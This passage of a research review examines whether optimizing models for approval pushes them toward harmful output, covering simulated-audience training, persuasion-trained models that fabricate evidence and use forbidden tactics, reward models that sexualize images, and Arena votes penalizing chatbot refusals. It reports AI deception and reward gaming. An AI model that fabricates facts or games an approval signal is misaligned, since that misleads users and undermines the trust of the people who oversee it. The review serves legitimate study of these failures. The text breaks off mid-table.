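Advertisers have run into the same problem. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a language model trained on the performance of real ads. The reward model picked the better of two ads only about 57% of the time. The language model tended to write longer and longer text, so the researchers penalized length. Because optimizing too hard for a weak predictor mostly exploits its errors, they also used a second reward model and a small set of human judgements to choose which version of the language model to keep.

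A change in length can also alter a model's tone, because a short reply has less room for politeness or qualification. In the tweet experiment, short text increased compliance with harmful requests far more than popular text did. Researchers who find that a model became blunter after training on likes should compare it with a model trained on equally short text that received no likes.

### Jokes

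The reasons to expect a drift toward transgression are stronger for jokes than for other kinds of writing, but there is less evidence from training. The September 2025 survey *Who's Laughing Now?* still listed training on human preferences as a promising direction for computer-generated humour. Tikhonov and Ivanov warn that humour easily becomes toxic or offensive, and they recommend explicit safety filters. Their own system selects jokes but does not train the model that writes them.

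Dogra and colleagues report the most relevant results. They also selected punchlines, in their case by predicted r/Jokes upvotes, without training on the scores. Among the selected jokes, strongly stereotyped ones had an average predicted score up to 7% higher than those without stereotypes. Toxic jokes scored about 6% higher than non-toxic ones. The gaps reached 10% and 20% for some of the language models.

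The higher average score for edgy winners is some evidence that upvotes on r/Jokes favour edgy material. But the comparison includes only winning jokes, not the full batch of candidates, so it doesn't show how often selection replaced a mild joke with an edgy one.

The starting material was also unusually edgy. Dogra and colleagues took their set-ups from jokes with the stereotype in the punchline, so the language models received a neutral opening and could supply a stereotype of their own. Before any selection, classifiers labelled 55% of the resulting jokes as stereotyped and 71% as toxic. A general-purpose language model labelled only 35% of the same jokes as toxic. When two measures differ this much, a difference of a few percent in humour scores is hard to interpret.

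The researchers also had a language model rate the jokes directly. It rated 81% of the strongly stereotyped jokes "hilarious", compared with 69% of those without stereotypes. It gave the same rating to 90.5% of the mildly toxic jokes and 83% of the severely toxic ones, and less often to the non-toxic ones, which fits the benign violation account. These ratings came from a model rather than from people, but they suggest that an automated judge could push a model toward edgy jokes without any crowd being involved.

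For evidence from people, Dogra and colleagues turned to a separate collection of satirical headlines written by three language models. Human readers had already marked each headline as funny or not. These are the shares that an automatic judge labelled as stereotyped:

| Headlines written by | Funny | Not funny |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 20.5% | 15.8% |
| GPT-4 | 20.5% | 9.1% |
| Mistral | 23.5% | 15.4% |

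For all three models, funny headlines were stereotyped more often than unfunny ones, but the groups are small. The percentages for GPT-4 fit 8 of 39 funny headlines and 5 of 55 unfunny ones. Across all three models, the percentages imply 25 of 117 funny headlines and 21 of 158 unfunny ones, a gap that chance could easily produce.

Toxicity was slightly more common among the funny headlines from GPT-4 and Mistral, and less common among those from ChatGPT-3.5. The same judge labelled about 82% of the original, serious headlines as toxic, probably because of the grim subjects in the news. If so, its toxicity labels are a poor guide to whether people found rude headlines funnier.

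## Language models trained to win over a simulated audience

Because real readers are slow and expensive to recruit, some researchers use a second language model to simulate the audience. The best-known experiment of this kind is El and Zou's *Moloch's Bargain*, which they released in October 2025 and presented at the ICML machine learning conference in 2026. The name comes from an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, as Language Log's *"Moloch's bargain"?* explains. In the essay, Moloch stands for races to the bottom that nobody can leave, even though nobody wants them.

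### How the training worked

El and Zou trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on three tasks. For sales, the model turned an Amazon product description into a one-paragraph pitch. For elections, it turned a congressional candidate's biography into a short speech. For social media, it wrote a post about a news article.

The instructions required both popularity and accuracy. The social media model had to write a post "aimed at getting the most likes, while staying faithful to the facts". Under the other two instructions, the model likewise had to stick to the product description or the biography.

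GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, played an audience of 20 film characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. The model being trained wrote two messages based on the same source. For each character, GPT-4o-mini wrote some thoughts about the two messages and then chose one to buy from, vote for or "like". The majority's choice won.

In one version of the training, the model learned to reproduce the winning messages. In another, it also learned to write the audience's comments, which might explain why a message won. Both versions use best-of-n selection with n = 2, followed by training on the winners. A message that won by 11 votes to 9 counted as much as one that won unanimously.

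El and Zou then had the audience choose between messages from the trained and untrained models. Separately, they used GPT-4o, a larger model, to check the messages for five kinds of harm.

### What the percentages amount to

El and Zou report in their abstract that a 7.5% boost in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. A Language Log reader complained about the "spurious precision" of such figures, but a bigger problem is that the two percentages measure different things. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Training For Engagement Can Degrade Alignment*, the 7.5% boost means that the trained model won 57.5% of contests and the untrained one 42.5%. The 188.6% is a relative increase, from 1.66% of posts to 4.79%.

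Two of the three headline comparisons also mix results from different training runs. For sales, the abstract pairs a 6.3-point gain with a 14.0% rise in deception. The gain came from the Llama model trained only on winning pitches, and that model's deception rose by 5.7%. The 14.0% rise came from the version also trained on the comments. For elections, the abstract pairs Llama's 4.9-point gain with increases in disinformation and populism from a version of Qwen that gained only 2.4 points.

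Nearly all the published rates correspond to whole numbers out of 1,024, so El and Zou probably probed one message for each of 1,024 products, candidates or articles. On that assumption, the headline harms look like this:

| Harm | Headline rise | Rate before and after | Messages out of 1,024 | Change relative to chance variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive pitches (Llama) | 14.0% | 2.28% → 2.60% | 23 → 27 | 0.5–0.8 |
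| Disinformation in speeches (Qwen) | 22.3% | 5.70% → 6.97% | 58 → 71 | 1.2–2.1 |
| Populism in speeches (Qwen) | 12.5% | 26.7% → 30.0% | 273 → 307 | 1.7–2.9 |
| Disinformation in posts (Qwen) | 188.6% | 1.66% → 4.79% | 17 → 49 | 4.0–7.0 |
| Unsafe encouragement in posts (Qwen) | 16.3% | 1.60% → 1.86% | 16 → 19 | 0.4–0.8 |

The last column divides the difference between the two counts of bad posts by the difference expected from chance. Even two batches from the same unchanged model would usually contain different numbers of bad posts. When bad posts are rare, the two counts typically differ by about the square root of their sum. For 17 and 49, that is about 8 posts, and the actual difference of 32 is four times as large. A ratio of about 2 is the usual threshold for ruling out chance.

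El and Zou ran each test three times and averaged the results. The lower ratio is correct if the three runs contain no more information than one, and the higher ratio is correct if they are fully independent. The runs probably reused the same source texts, so the correct ratio should lie between the two.

By this measure, the rise in Qwen's disinformation on social media is real. The rise in populism is probably real too, and the rise in election disinformation is doubtful. The increases in deceptive pitches and unsafe encouragement could easily be due to chance. Llama's largest relative increase in unsafe encouragement, 39.8%, was from 10 posts to 14.

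Llama's disinformation on social media fell instead, from 7.78% of posts to 5.53%, or from about 80 posts to 57. The drop is 2.0 to 3.5 times the chance variation, so it's better supported than most of the harms reported in the abstract. Llama started with a much higher rate than Qwen, but the two were close after training.

### False figures and populist slogans

Most of these harms are falsehoods, which can appear in messages that aren't rude, as in two of El and Zou's examples. The disinformation probe tests whether a message contains any number or quantitative claim missing from the source. In the disinformation example, the article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, and the trained model wrote that 80 people had died. In the sales example, it wrote that a case for a Garmin watch was made of silicone, which the product description did not mention.

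The probe would also flag a correct figure that the model had learned elsewhere, and it would miss an invented quotation.

Populism is the closest of the five to transgression as defined here. In El and Zou's example, the untrained model's text described a candidate as a "powerful defender of our Constitution". After training, the speech included a promise to stand against "the radical progressive left's assault on our Constitution". The model added this attack on an opposing group without being instructed to.

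But the populism probe looks for charged language in general, such as "take back", "fight for the people" or "the system is broken", rather than attacks on opponents. Some of this is standard campaign talk, and a good deal of it comes from the biographies. In one that El and Zou print, the candidate is fighting regulations that are "crushing small businesses". So the increase from 26.7% to 30.0% reflects an unknown mix of partisan attacks and clichés.

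Unsafe encouragement, such as promoting violence or dangerous stunts, would often be transgressive as well, but its measurement is the weakest. El and Zou checked each probe by hand on ten messages labelled positive and ten labelled negative. For four of the probes, people disagreed with 2 of the 20 labels. For unsafe encouragement, they disagreed with 4 of the 10 positive labels. Ten negatives are also too few to detect a low rate of false alarms. If the probe wrongly flagged just 1% of harmless posts, those errors would account for more than half of the 16 posts it flagged before training.

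None of the probes tested for insults, slurs, sexual content or taboo jokes, so the published results would not show whether training made the posts cruder in any of those ways.

### Changing the audience

El and Zou repeated everything with a different audience. Instead of film characters, GPT-4o-mini played people described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The trained models won over this audience at least as easily, but the harms changed. These are the average relative changes across both models and both kinds of training:

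| Harm | Film characters | Demographic profiles |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive pitches | +29.1% | +18.0% |
| Populism in speeches | +9.8% | +19.3% |
| Disinformation in speeches | +25.4% | 0.0% |
| Disinformation in posts | +71.1% | +9.2% |
| Unsafe encouragement in posts | +22.1% | −5.7% |

El and Zou conclude that their results for populism and misrepresentation are robust to the choice of audience, while those for the other harms are more sensitive to it. Populism rose in all eight combinations of model, training method and audience, which is better evidence than any single percentage. It is also the only measure that overlaps with transgression.

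The untrained models give a rough idea of how much the measurements vary without training. They had no contact with either audience, so their rates should have been about the same in both experiments. But untrained Llama produced disinformation in 7.78% of posts in one experiment and 5.86% in the other. That gap is nearly as large as the drop in disinformation after training, so training may not explain the whole drop. Llama's rate of populism also differed by about 2 points between the two baselines, roughly as much as it rose when the model trained on the film characters' choices and comments.

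The 188.6% figure has the same problem. When Qwen also learned the comments, 4.79% of its posts contained disinformation whichever audience it had trained on. That is a rise of 189% from a baseline of 1.66%, but 77% from the second experiment's baseline of 2.70%. The increase still looks real, but when Qwen trained only on the winning posts, disinformation more than doubled with the first audience and fell slightly with the second. Perhaps learning to write an audience's comments makes a model depart from its sources more than learning which posts won does.

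El and Zou also didn't compare their trained models with models trained on randomly chosen messages, only with untrained ones. In the tweet experiment by Xing and colleagues, training on randomly chosen tweets produced most of the damage. Without a random control, it's hard to know how much of the change in Qwen came from the audience's choices.

### A simulated jury

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) came closest to a replication in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*. They trained small Qwen models to act as prosecutors in historical trials from London's Old Bailey, while a larger Qwen model played a juror. The reward was the rise in the juror's belief that the defendant was guilty. Each trial came with a fixed list of evidence, which made fabrications easier to spot than in an open-ended debate.

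When the juror started with a 10% belief in guilt, the 4-billion-parameter model raised that to 59% on average before training and 96% after. Training also increased its fabricated claims from about one per trial to more than six. The tendency to fabricate carried over to two tasks that were not part of the training, selling a house and giving nutrition advice.

Wei and colleagues tracked 11 kinds of misconduct, including threats and social punishment. The kinds that grew most were false information, misrepresentation and "belief coercion", which covers lines such as "I urge you to update your belief". This content is false or pushy, but few audiences would find it shocking.

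Fabrication and coercion were among the tactics associated with the largest changes in the juror's belief, but so were some legitimate tactics, including appeals to logic. The reward did not distinguish between honest and dishonest ways of winning.

Like El and Zou's experiment, this one found that small models trained only to win over another model start inventing facts, and that telling them not to is a weak defence. Wei and colleagues gave some models a full list of forbidden tactics, which helped at first, but the effect wore off as training went on. The models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that a tactic was forbidden just before they used it. But being rewarded for changing a juror's mind is quite different from being rewarded for being liked, and jokes don't involve evidence that a model could fabricate.

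### The test with real shoppers

El and Zou also tested one trained model on people. They showed each of 40 participants about 25 pairs of product descriptions, one from the trained Llama model and one from the untrained version. After they excluded participants who failed attention checks, 925 choices remained. The trained model won 520 of them, or 56.2%, close to the 55.9% it had won with the simulated audience.

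This is a success for the simulation, but the evidence is weaker than the number of choices makes it look, because there were only 49 products and El and Zou's significance test counts 19 people's opinions of the same two descriptions as 19 independent results.

The test also can't show that shoppers reward deception. The probe flagged only about 2.6% of the trained model's pitches as deceptive, so the 49 pitches probably included one or two deceptive ones. People must have preferred the trained model mostly for other reasons, such as livelier writing.

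Training added invented figures to about 3% of Qwen's posts. Even if this had raised each of those posts' chance of winning from 50% to 100%, it would explain only 1.6 points of the 7.5-point gain with the simulated audience. Unless the probe missed many falsehoods, they were largely a by-product of training for other qualities the audience liked.

El and Zou recruited no people for the election or social media tasks. They acknowledge that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalize made-up claims, which might reduce the harm. A test with product descriptions does not show whether real voters would choose the harsher, more populist speech.

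### How well a model predicts a crowd

*Training For Engagement Can Degrade Alignment* calls the use of a few simulated personas "a significant limitation", and research from 2026 mostly supports this judgement. GPT-4o-mini looks like a particularly unlucky choice of model for simulating them. In *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction of human social media*, Bojić, Felfernig and colleagues (2026) asked 1,511 Serbians how they would react to 56 posts, then had 27 language models predict the answers from each person's profile. GPT-4o-mini came last, correctly predicting 62.9% of the separate yes-or-no reactions (like, dislike, comment, share or none). Answering "no" to everything would have scored about 79%.

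The better models also struggled, especially with negative posts, which matter most here. When Bojić and colleagues had four of the best models choose only between like and dislike, the models were right 67.9% of the time for positive posts and 54.8% for negative ones.

A majority vote among 20 personas can cancel out random mistakes, but not a bias they share because one model plays them all. *Do Synthetic Personas Predict Real Audience Response?* (Maiorano, 2026) provides a check on this by using Upworthy's old headline tests to compare a panel of ten personas with the same model answering as a generic reader. The panel picked the most-clicked headline 39% of the time with one model and 42% with another, while the generic reader did so 55% and 62% of the time. The panel did better than the generic reader in a less carefully matched comparison using Reddit votes, so personas don't always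 make predictions worse.

Jung and An (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, used the same archive to compare asking a model with training it on clicks. When asked which of two headlines it would click, an 8-billion-parameter model picked the one real readers clicked more 53.7% of the time, barely better than chance. After training on click records, the same model reached 86.5%. Claude Opus 5.5, which is far larger, reached 72.1% without such training. Before training, the small model favoured headlines with question marks, which real readers clicked less.

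Jung and An found a similar gap for likes, which are closer to the approval in El and Zou's social media task. On 200 new short videos, a model that they simply asked was right 58% of the time, compared with 78% for one trained on real likes. A developer can therefore learn what a crowd rewards much more accurately from data on its actual responses than by asking a model.

Simulated customers also resist less than real ones. In *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, Chen (2026) had language models write the customer's next message at various points in 2,790 real conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service. Among customers who ultimately did not buy, 25.1% of the real messages expressed resistance, compared with 13.5% of the simulated ones. Chen warns that an agent trained on such simulated customers would learn that pressure works. El and Zou's simulated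 shoppers could not walk away, because their instructions were to buy one of the two products.

If simulated people are too patient with a pushy salesman, they may also be too patient with an offensive joke, or they may fail to enjoy it, but the evidence is patchy. *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (2025) reports that conversations between simulated people are more positive than real ones. *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (2025) reports that simulated users write few toxic replies by default, but when researchers show them a real user's tweets, they often write something more toxic than those tweets. A simulated audience's tolerance for rudeness could therefore depend heavily on how the researchers describe its members.

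The most direct evidence comes from a social network whose members are all language models. In *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026), accounts that posted toxic content got more engagement than accounts that didn't. But 80% of the toxic accounts got slightly more engagement on their non-toxic posts, so the toxicity itself probably didn't attract the extra engagement. A developer who trained a model on that crowd's reactions would have little reason to expect it to become more toxic, and no good way to know whether a human crowd would react the same way.

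## Image models trained on people's picture choices

Simulated audiences can't settle what real people reward, and the studies of real votes on text either filtered out sexual content or didn't measure it. Image models are a better place to look for it. Researchers have collected about 1.5 million choices between AI pictures, and others have tested whether optimizing for such choices adds nudity that nobody requested. (The sexual images that made the chatbot Grok notorious are a different matter, because users asked for them.)

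### How picture choices become scores

Three reward models for pictures appear throughout this research: PickScore, the Human Preference Score (HPS) and ImageReward. Each scores a picture together with its prompt.

PickScore comes from *Pick-a-Pic*, a web app that Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) advertised on Twitter, Facebook, Discord and Reddit. Users typed their own prompts, saw two pictures, and clicked the one they preferred or declared a tie. The app then replaced the losing picture with a new one, and repeated the process until the user changed the prompt. The training data contains 583,747 of these comparisons from 4,375 anonymized users.

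Kirstain and colleagues banned users who made sexual images and blocked prompts containing phrases on a list. They acknowledged that some sexual prompts and images got through. A list of phrases can't block a nude picture that the image model generates from an innocent prompt.

To build PickScore, the researchers started with CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture matches a text. They trained it to score chosen pictures higher than rejected ones, using the Bradley-Terry formula described earlier and treating a tie as a 50% chance for each picture. On new pairs, PickScore predicted users' choices with 70.5% accuracy, compared with 68.0% for the researchers' friends and colleagues and 56.8% for guessing.

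For *Human Preference Score v2*, the second version of HPS, Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) hired 57 contractors, 32 women and 25 men, with no special training in art, to rank pictures. Most of the prompts came from DiffusionDB, a public collection of prompts that people had typed into an image generator. ChatGPT rewrote these as plain sentences, and the researchers dropped any that a classifier rated as too sexual or that the safety checker of DALL·E 2, an OpenAI image model, rejected. The instructions asked contractors to base their rankings on "universal and personal aesthetic appeal" and to rank a clearly better-looking picture above one that matched the prompt better.

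In *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) also used DiffusionDB, but they recruited annotators through a data-labelling company and asked them to judge harm. Before ranking the pictures, annotators rated how well each one matched its prompt and how realistic it was, and flagged problems such as sexual or violent content. Under the instructions, pornographic pictures counted as harmful, and harmlessness usually mattered more than matching the prompt. Nudity was acceptable if the prompt called for art, but not in pictures of real people. Annotators could skip prompts that made them uncomfortable, including pornographic ones.

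| | PickScore | HPS v2 | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose | Web users | 57 contractors | Annotators from a labelling company |
| Prompts | Users' own | Mostly other people's, rewritten and filtered | Other people's, as typed |
| Task | Pick one of two, or a tie | Rank groups of pictures | Rate, flag problems, then rank |
| Main instruction | Personal preference | Looks, then match to prompt | Match, realism and harmlessness |
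| Comparisons | 584,000 | 798,000 | 137,000 |

Developers use these scores for best-of-n selection, for training and for comparing image models. In a test by Kirstain and colleagues, people preferred PickScore's selection from a batch over the image model's ordinary output 71% of the time. The score tracks something people like, but it may track several things at once.

### Raising the score on harmless prompts

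Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, tested what happens to pictures of people when a computer pushes these scores up. An image model starts from random noise and turns it into a picture that fits the prompt, so different noise gives a different picture. The researchers left the image model unchanged and adjusted the noise in 100 small steps, using a method called ReNO:

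$$\varepsilon_{t+1} = \varepsilon_t + \eta \nabla_{\varepsilon_t}\left[K(\varepsilon_t) + \lambda R(G(\varepsilon_t, p), p)\right]$$

Here $\varepsilon_t$ is the noise at step $t$, $G(\varepsilon_t, p)$ is the picture it produces for prompt $p$, and $R$ is the picture's score. The symbol $\nabla$ is the gradient, the direction of change that raises the quantity in brackets fastest. The step size is $\eta$, the weight on the score is $\lambda$, and $K$ keeps the noise close to ordinary random noise. Like best-of-n selection, the method looks for pictures with high scores, but it moves steadily toward higher scores instead of trying pictures at random.

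The researchers prompted three image models (SDXL-Turbo, SD-Turbo and a fast version of PixArt-α) for a "full body photo" of a man or woman, often specifying an ethnicity and an everyday situation such as eating a pizza, holding a book or riding a bike. A few situations, such as running on a beach, make bare skin fairly likely. That shouldn't bias the results much, because the researchers compared each prompt's pictures before and after optimization.

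One measure of sexualization was a classifier that sorted pictures into four levels of sexual content (neutral, low, medium and high), with every picture above neutral counted as flagged. The other was software that measured how much of the visible person was bare skin, not counting the face.

Optimizing for PickScore raised the share of flagged pictures by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 points for men. Bare skin increased 2.3 times as much for women as for men. PickScore with PixArt-α had the largest rise of any pairing of score and image model, at 25 points. In the examples that Abdel Magid and colleagues print, women lose their clothes during the optimization or end up in sexualized poses.

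This is the clearest case so far of approval leading to transgressive content. The reward came from real people's choices, the prompts were harmless, and the pictures became more sexual than those from the starting versions. But the 19-point increase includes pictures that the classifier rated only "low", so it doesn't mean an extra fifth of the women were naked. The skin measurement helps because it doesn't depend on a classifier's cutoff.

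### Was it PickScore or the optimization?

PickScore raised both measures more than any of the other scores, which included HPS, ImageReward, unmodified CLIP and a popular "aesthetic score" that ignores the prompt. But ImageReward and the aesthetic score produced a gap between women and men similar to PickScore's when used with SD-Turbo. The ImageReward result is surprising because its annotators had instructions to mark down pornographic pictures.

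Abdel Magid and colleagues also included a control reward that was not trained on any data and depended only on the amount of fine detail in the picture. If altering the noise were enough to undress people in the pictures, optimizing for this reward should have done so as effectively as optimizing for PickScore, but it did not.

However, the control rewards fine detail according to the main text, but the lack of it according to the appendix. Neither version is entirely neutral about clothing, because patterned clothes contain more fine detail than smooth skin. A reward for detail might keep people dressed, while a reward for smoothness might do the opposite.

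PickScore may also simply have put more pressure on the model than the other scores did. The scores run on different scales, so the researchers gave each one a different weight, from 0.01 for CLIP to 5 for HPS. These weights were the method's defaults, and they don't guarantee equal pressure.

Another of their experiments suggests that weak optimization pressure doesn't explain the results for HPS and ImageReward. The researchers started with pictures of people from various ethnic groups and used prompts that mentioned only a job, such as "photo of a doctor". After optimization, an automatic test classed 89% of the non-White people as White with HPS and 76% with ImageReward, compared with 36% with CLIP. Optimizing for ImageReward also turned more than 39% of the women into men. The pressure from both scores was clearly strong enough to transform a picture, but mostly not in transgressive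 ways. Changing who appears in a picture is a serious bias, but it isn't transgressive as defined here.

Differences in protections may help explain why PickScore had the largest effect of the three main scores. The HPS contractors saw few sexual prompts, but their instructions focused on how the images looked. ImageReward's annotators had instructions about harm, but their prompts were less heavily filtered. PickScore's only protections were its bans and its list of phrases.

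Comparing the three scores can't show that either protection caused the difference, because the projects also had different raters, pictures and amounts of data, and ImageReward started from a different model from the other two. An experiment could change one factor at a time, for example by giving the same pictures to the same people with and without the instruction about harm.

### Attractive faces

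Perhaps optimizing for PickScore leads to images of undressed women because people like looking at attractive bodies. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, studied a milder version of this idea, using faces. They asked 47 people to rank sets of four faces that were supposedly all made by AI, though half were real photographs. Some participants ranked the pictures by "image fidelity/quality" and others by their "aesthetic preference". Everyone then rated how attractive each face was.

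When the researchers compared only the real photographs, people tended to rank the faces they found more attractive higher. They did this under both instructions, but more strongly when ranking by aesthetic preference. The photographs should all have been equally realistic, so attractiveness seems to have influenced judgements of quality.

One weakness is that participants rated attractiveness after ranking the pictures, so some may have rated a face highly to be consistent with their earlier choice. Picture quality may also have influenced the ratings, since a well-lit photograph can make its subject look more attractive.

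To show how large the effect could be, Mannering and colleagues fed the rankings into a simulated leaderboard that used Elo, the chess rating system. More attractive AI faces finished about 124 Elo points ahead of less attractive real ones, equivalent to winning 67% of the time. When the real faces were more attractive, they led by only 12 Elo points, or about 52% of wins. The difference in attractiveness was also much smaller in that comparison (10 points out of 100, against 34), so the two comparisons aren't equivalent tests.

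They then tested whether reward models had picked up the same bias. Starting from 100 faces, they used software to adjust 40 features one at a time, such as hair colour, smiling, age and overall attractiveness. These are the correlations between the size of the "attractive" edit and the score:

| Reward model | Correlation with attractiveness | Strongest of the 40 features? |
|---|---|---|
| HPS v2.1 | 0.68 | Yes |
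| PickScore | 0.64 | Yes |
| HPS v3 | 0.52 | Yes |
| MPS | 0.49 | Yes |
| ImageReward | 0.30 | No |

MPS is another score trained on people's choices. The controls were CLIP and the aesthetic score, and attractiveness wasn't among the five strongest features for either. CLIP is the more useful control because several of the preference models began as CLIP and acquired the bias only after further training on human choices. Mannering and colleagues say the aesthetic score wasn't trained on human preferences, but Wu and colleagues report that its developers trained it on people's ratings of photographs and AI images. It is therefore a control for training on choices between pictures, but not for training on human taste.

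ImageReward was the least affected of the five. When another AI model wrote an individual caption for each face, ImageReward's scores were no longer linked to attractiveness. Mannering and colleagues suggest this may be because its instructions focus on accuracy and harm. Their experiment with two instructions supports this idea, although asking about quality reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

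The bias also affects what image models produce. The researchers gave PixArt-α the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face" and adjusted the noise for 20 steps to raise the HPS v2.1 score. Predicted attractiveness rose from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the optimization overrode the request. Fine-tuning on HPS v2.1 or PickScore also made the people shown more attractive, younger and more often female.

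None of this is transgressive. A prettier face than the user requested pleases the viewer but follows the request less closely, so it is closer to flattery than to shock. The results also weaken the theory that a preference for attractive people explains the nudity. HPS v2.1 responds to attractive faces at least as strongly as PickScore does, yet HPS sexualized pictures less in the other study. Unless the two versions of HPS differ substantially, something besides attractiveness must have pushed PickScore toward nudity.

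### Why PickScore undresses people

In *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two versions of the image model Stable Diffusion. They observed more "not safe for work" pictures, a label that mostly means sexual ones, after training on PickScore than after training on HPS v2, even when the prompts were innocent, but they gave no figures. Their observation adds to the noise experiment because here the training changed the image models themselves. Fine-tuning on both scores used prompts from Pick-a-Pic, so the prompts can't explain the difference.

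Jena and colleagues blamed the many sexual prompts in the data used to train PickScore. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) repeats this explanation in similar words, but neither paper tests it. At least two other explanations are possible.

**Sexual prompts in the data.** When someone asks for a nude and only one of the two pictures shows one, that picture will usually win. PickScore takes the prompt into account, so in principle it could learn to reward nudity only on request, but in practice it might learn to reward nudity whatever the prompt. Suppose that 100 pairs contain exactly one nude picture each. In 80 of them the user asked for nudity, and the nude picture wins 72 times. In the other 20 the user didn't, and it wins only 8 times. The nude picture therefore wins 80 of the 100 pairs. A reward model that ignored the prompts would score nude pictures about 1.4 points higher (the natural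 logarithm of 80/20), even though most users rejected them when they hadn't asked for nudity.

Sexual material in the source of the prompts is not enough by itself. HPS and ImageReward both drew on DiffusionDB, and *Stylebreeder* (2024) reports a substantial amount of potentially sexual content there too. It may matter how much of that content reached the raters and what they were instructed to do with it.

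*Is What You Ask For What You Get?* (2024), by some of the researchers who later ran the noise experiment, examined the winning pictures in ten samples of 1,000 comparisons from Pick-a-Pic. Users had chosen nude or sexualized pictures for prompts as plain as "An asian woman". The samples also contained child sexual abuse material, and after the researchers reported it, the team behind Pick-a-Pic took the dataset offline.

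This shows that pictures with unrequested nudity often won, but not that they won because people liked the nudity. The researchers looked only at winning pictures (and a random one of the two when there was a tie). If the losing pictures were just as sexual, users had no preference for nudity. Users may also have chosen a picture for its realism. Kirstain and colleagues found that users usually preferred pictures from the image model Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 to those from Stable Diffusion 2.1. If the preferred model also produced more nudity, PickScore could have learned to reward nudity from people who were choosing only for realism.

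**The image models may already have leaned toward sexual content.** Image models learn from pictures collected from the web, which contain a lot of pornography. *Multimodal datasets* (2021) describes how searches of one such collection for words like "Latina" and "nun" repeatedly returned sexual images. An image model trained on this material may need only a small push to sexualize women in response to an ordinary prompt. This could explain why the effect was largest with PixArt-α, but not why PickScore had a larger effect than other scores on the same image models.

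These explanations can all be partly true. Users who liked sexual pictures probably also wrote sexual prompts, and neither habit would matter if the image models couldn't draw nudity. A set of three tests would show how much each contributes:

| Test | If raters like unrequested nudity | If sexual prompts are to blame | If image models lean that way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts, one sexualized picture in the pair | It wins more than half the time | It wins half the time or less | It wins about half the time |
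| Retrain the score without sexual prompts | The effect remains | The effect disappears | The effect remains |
| Retrain the score on randomly shuffled choices | The effect disappears | The effect disappears | The effect remains |

The first test needs pairs that come from the same image model and are equally realistic, to avoid the problem with Dreamlike Photoreal. The other two tests must apply each retrained score equally strongly, perhaps by continuing until the pictures have changed by the same amount. The first test takes the least work, since it needs only the old records and a classifier, and it bears most directly on whether crowds reward sexual content.

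Until someone runs those tests, sexual prompts look like the most likely main cause of PickScore's preference for nudity. HPS started from the same kind of CLIP model, was trained on the choices of people judging how images looked, and came to favor pretty faces just as strongly, but its developers had removed most of the sexual prompts. This is only one comparison, and it leaves many questions open. Pick-a-Pic's users may also have actually liked nudity, which could easily explain part of the effect. They were choosing images for themselves in private, while the HPS contractors knew that someone would check their work.

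Pick-a-Pic has stayed in use despite the warnings. *Ranking-based Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models from Implicit User Feedback* (2025) acknowledges the sexual prompts in a later version of the dataset and uses HPS prompts in its user studies to avoid exposing participants to them. It still trains on Pick-a-Pic to allow a fair comparison with earlier methods. Any researcher who wants comparable results has the same reason to keep using it.

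### Video

Video models could have the same problem, because developers often train them with scores designed for still pictures. In *From Preferences to Prejudice*, Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025) examined gender and ethnic bias in the choices behind HPS and PickScore, in the scores themselves, and in a video model before and after fine-tuning on those scores. The prompts described a person doing one of 42 activities, such as baking, praying or riding, and other AI models judged the person's gender and ethnicity.

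The human choices favoured pictures of White people, the scores amplified this preference, and fine-tuning passed it on to the videos. Fine-tuning on a score that favoured one gender made the videos show more people of that gender. Fine-tuning also made the videos smoother and people's apparent gender and ethnicity more consistent from frame to frame, which made the stereotypes more stable.

Cai and colleagues measured who appeared in the videos but not what they wore, so their results are evidence of bias in representation, not sexualization. The results do show that preferences recorded in choices between still pictures can carry over to video. Since PickScore was among the scores they studied, a preference for bare skin could plausibly carry over too. Running a classifier for sexual content on videos from before and after the fine-tuning would be a simple test.

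## Chat assistants tuned to votes, thumbs and usage figures

People vote on chatbots' answers much as they vote on AI pictures. The best-known site for this is Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, where users type a prompt, read replies from two unnamed models, and pick the better one or declare a tie. Chat companies also collect thumbs up and down from their own users and measure how long those users stay. The votes and thumbs mostly show that people dislike refusals and enjoy agreement. Usage figures are more closely connected to sexual content, though apparently more through managers' decisions than through training.

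### Refusals lose votes

*LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) analysed 49,938 Arena comparisons, each from a conversation with a single prompt. Pasch labelled 3,500 replies by hand and trained a classifier to sort the rest. The classifier was 88% accurate in a test. An "ethical" refusal cites something like safety, law or morality. A "technical" refusal cites a lack of ability, such as having no access to today's gold price. A reply with a disclaimer mentions one of these concerns but still attempts the task.

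| Reply | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Answer with an ethical disclaimer | 38% | 34% | 28% |
| Answer with a technical disclaimer | 30% | 39% | 31% |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 46% | 39% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 51% | 41% |

Ethical refusals won just 4% of the time against ordinary answers. Answers with ethical disclaimers did surprisingly well overall, but partly because they were often paired with refusals. Against ordinary answers, they won 27% of the time.

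Voters were more forgiving of refusals when the request was plainly bad. Pasch ran the refused prompts through OpenAI's moderation tool, which checks for several kinds of sensitive content, and it flagged only 30% of them. The rest included requests for lighthearted jokes and ways to cheat in video games.

| Prompt that the model refused on ethical grounds | Number | Refusal won | Refusal lost |
|---|---|---|---|
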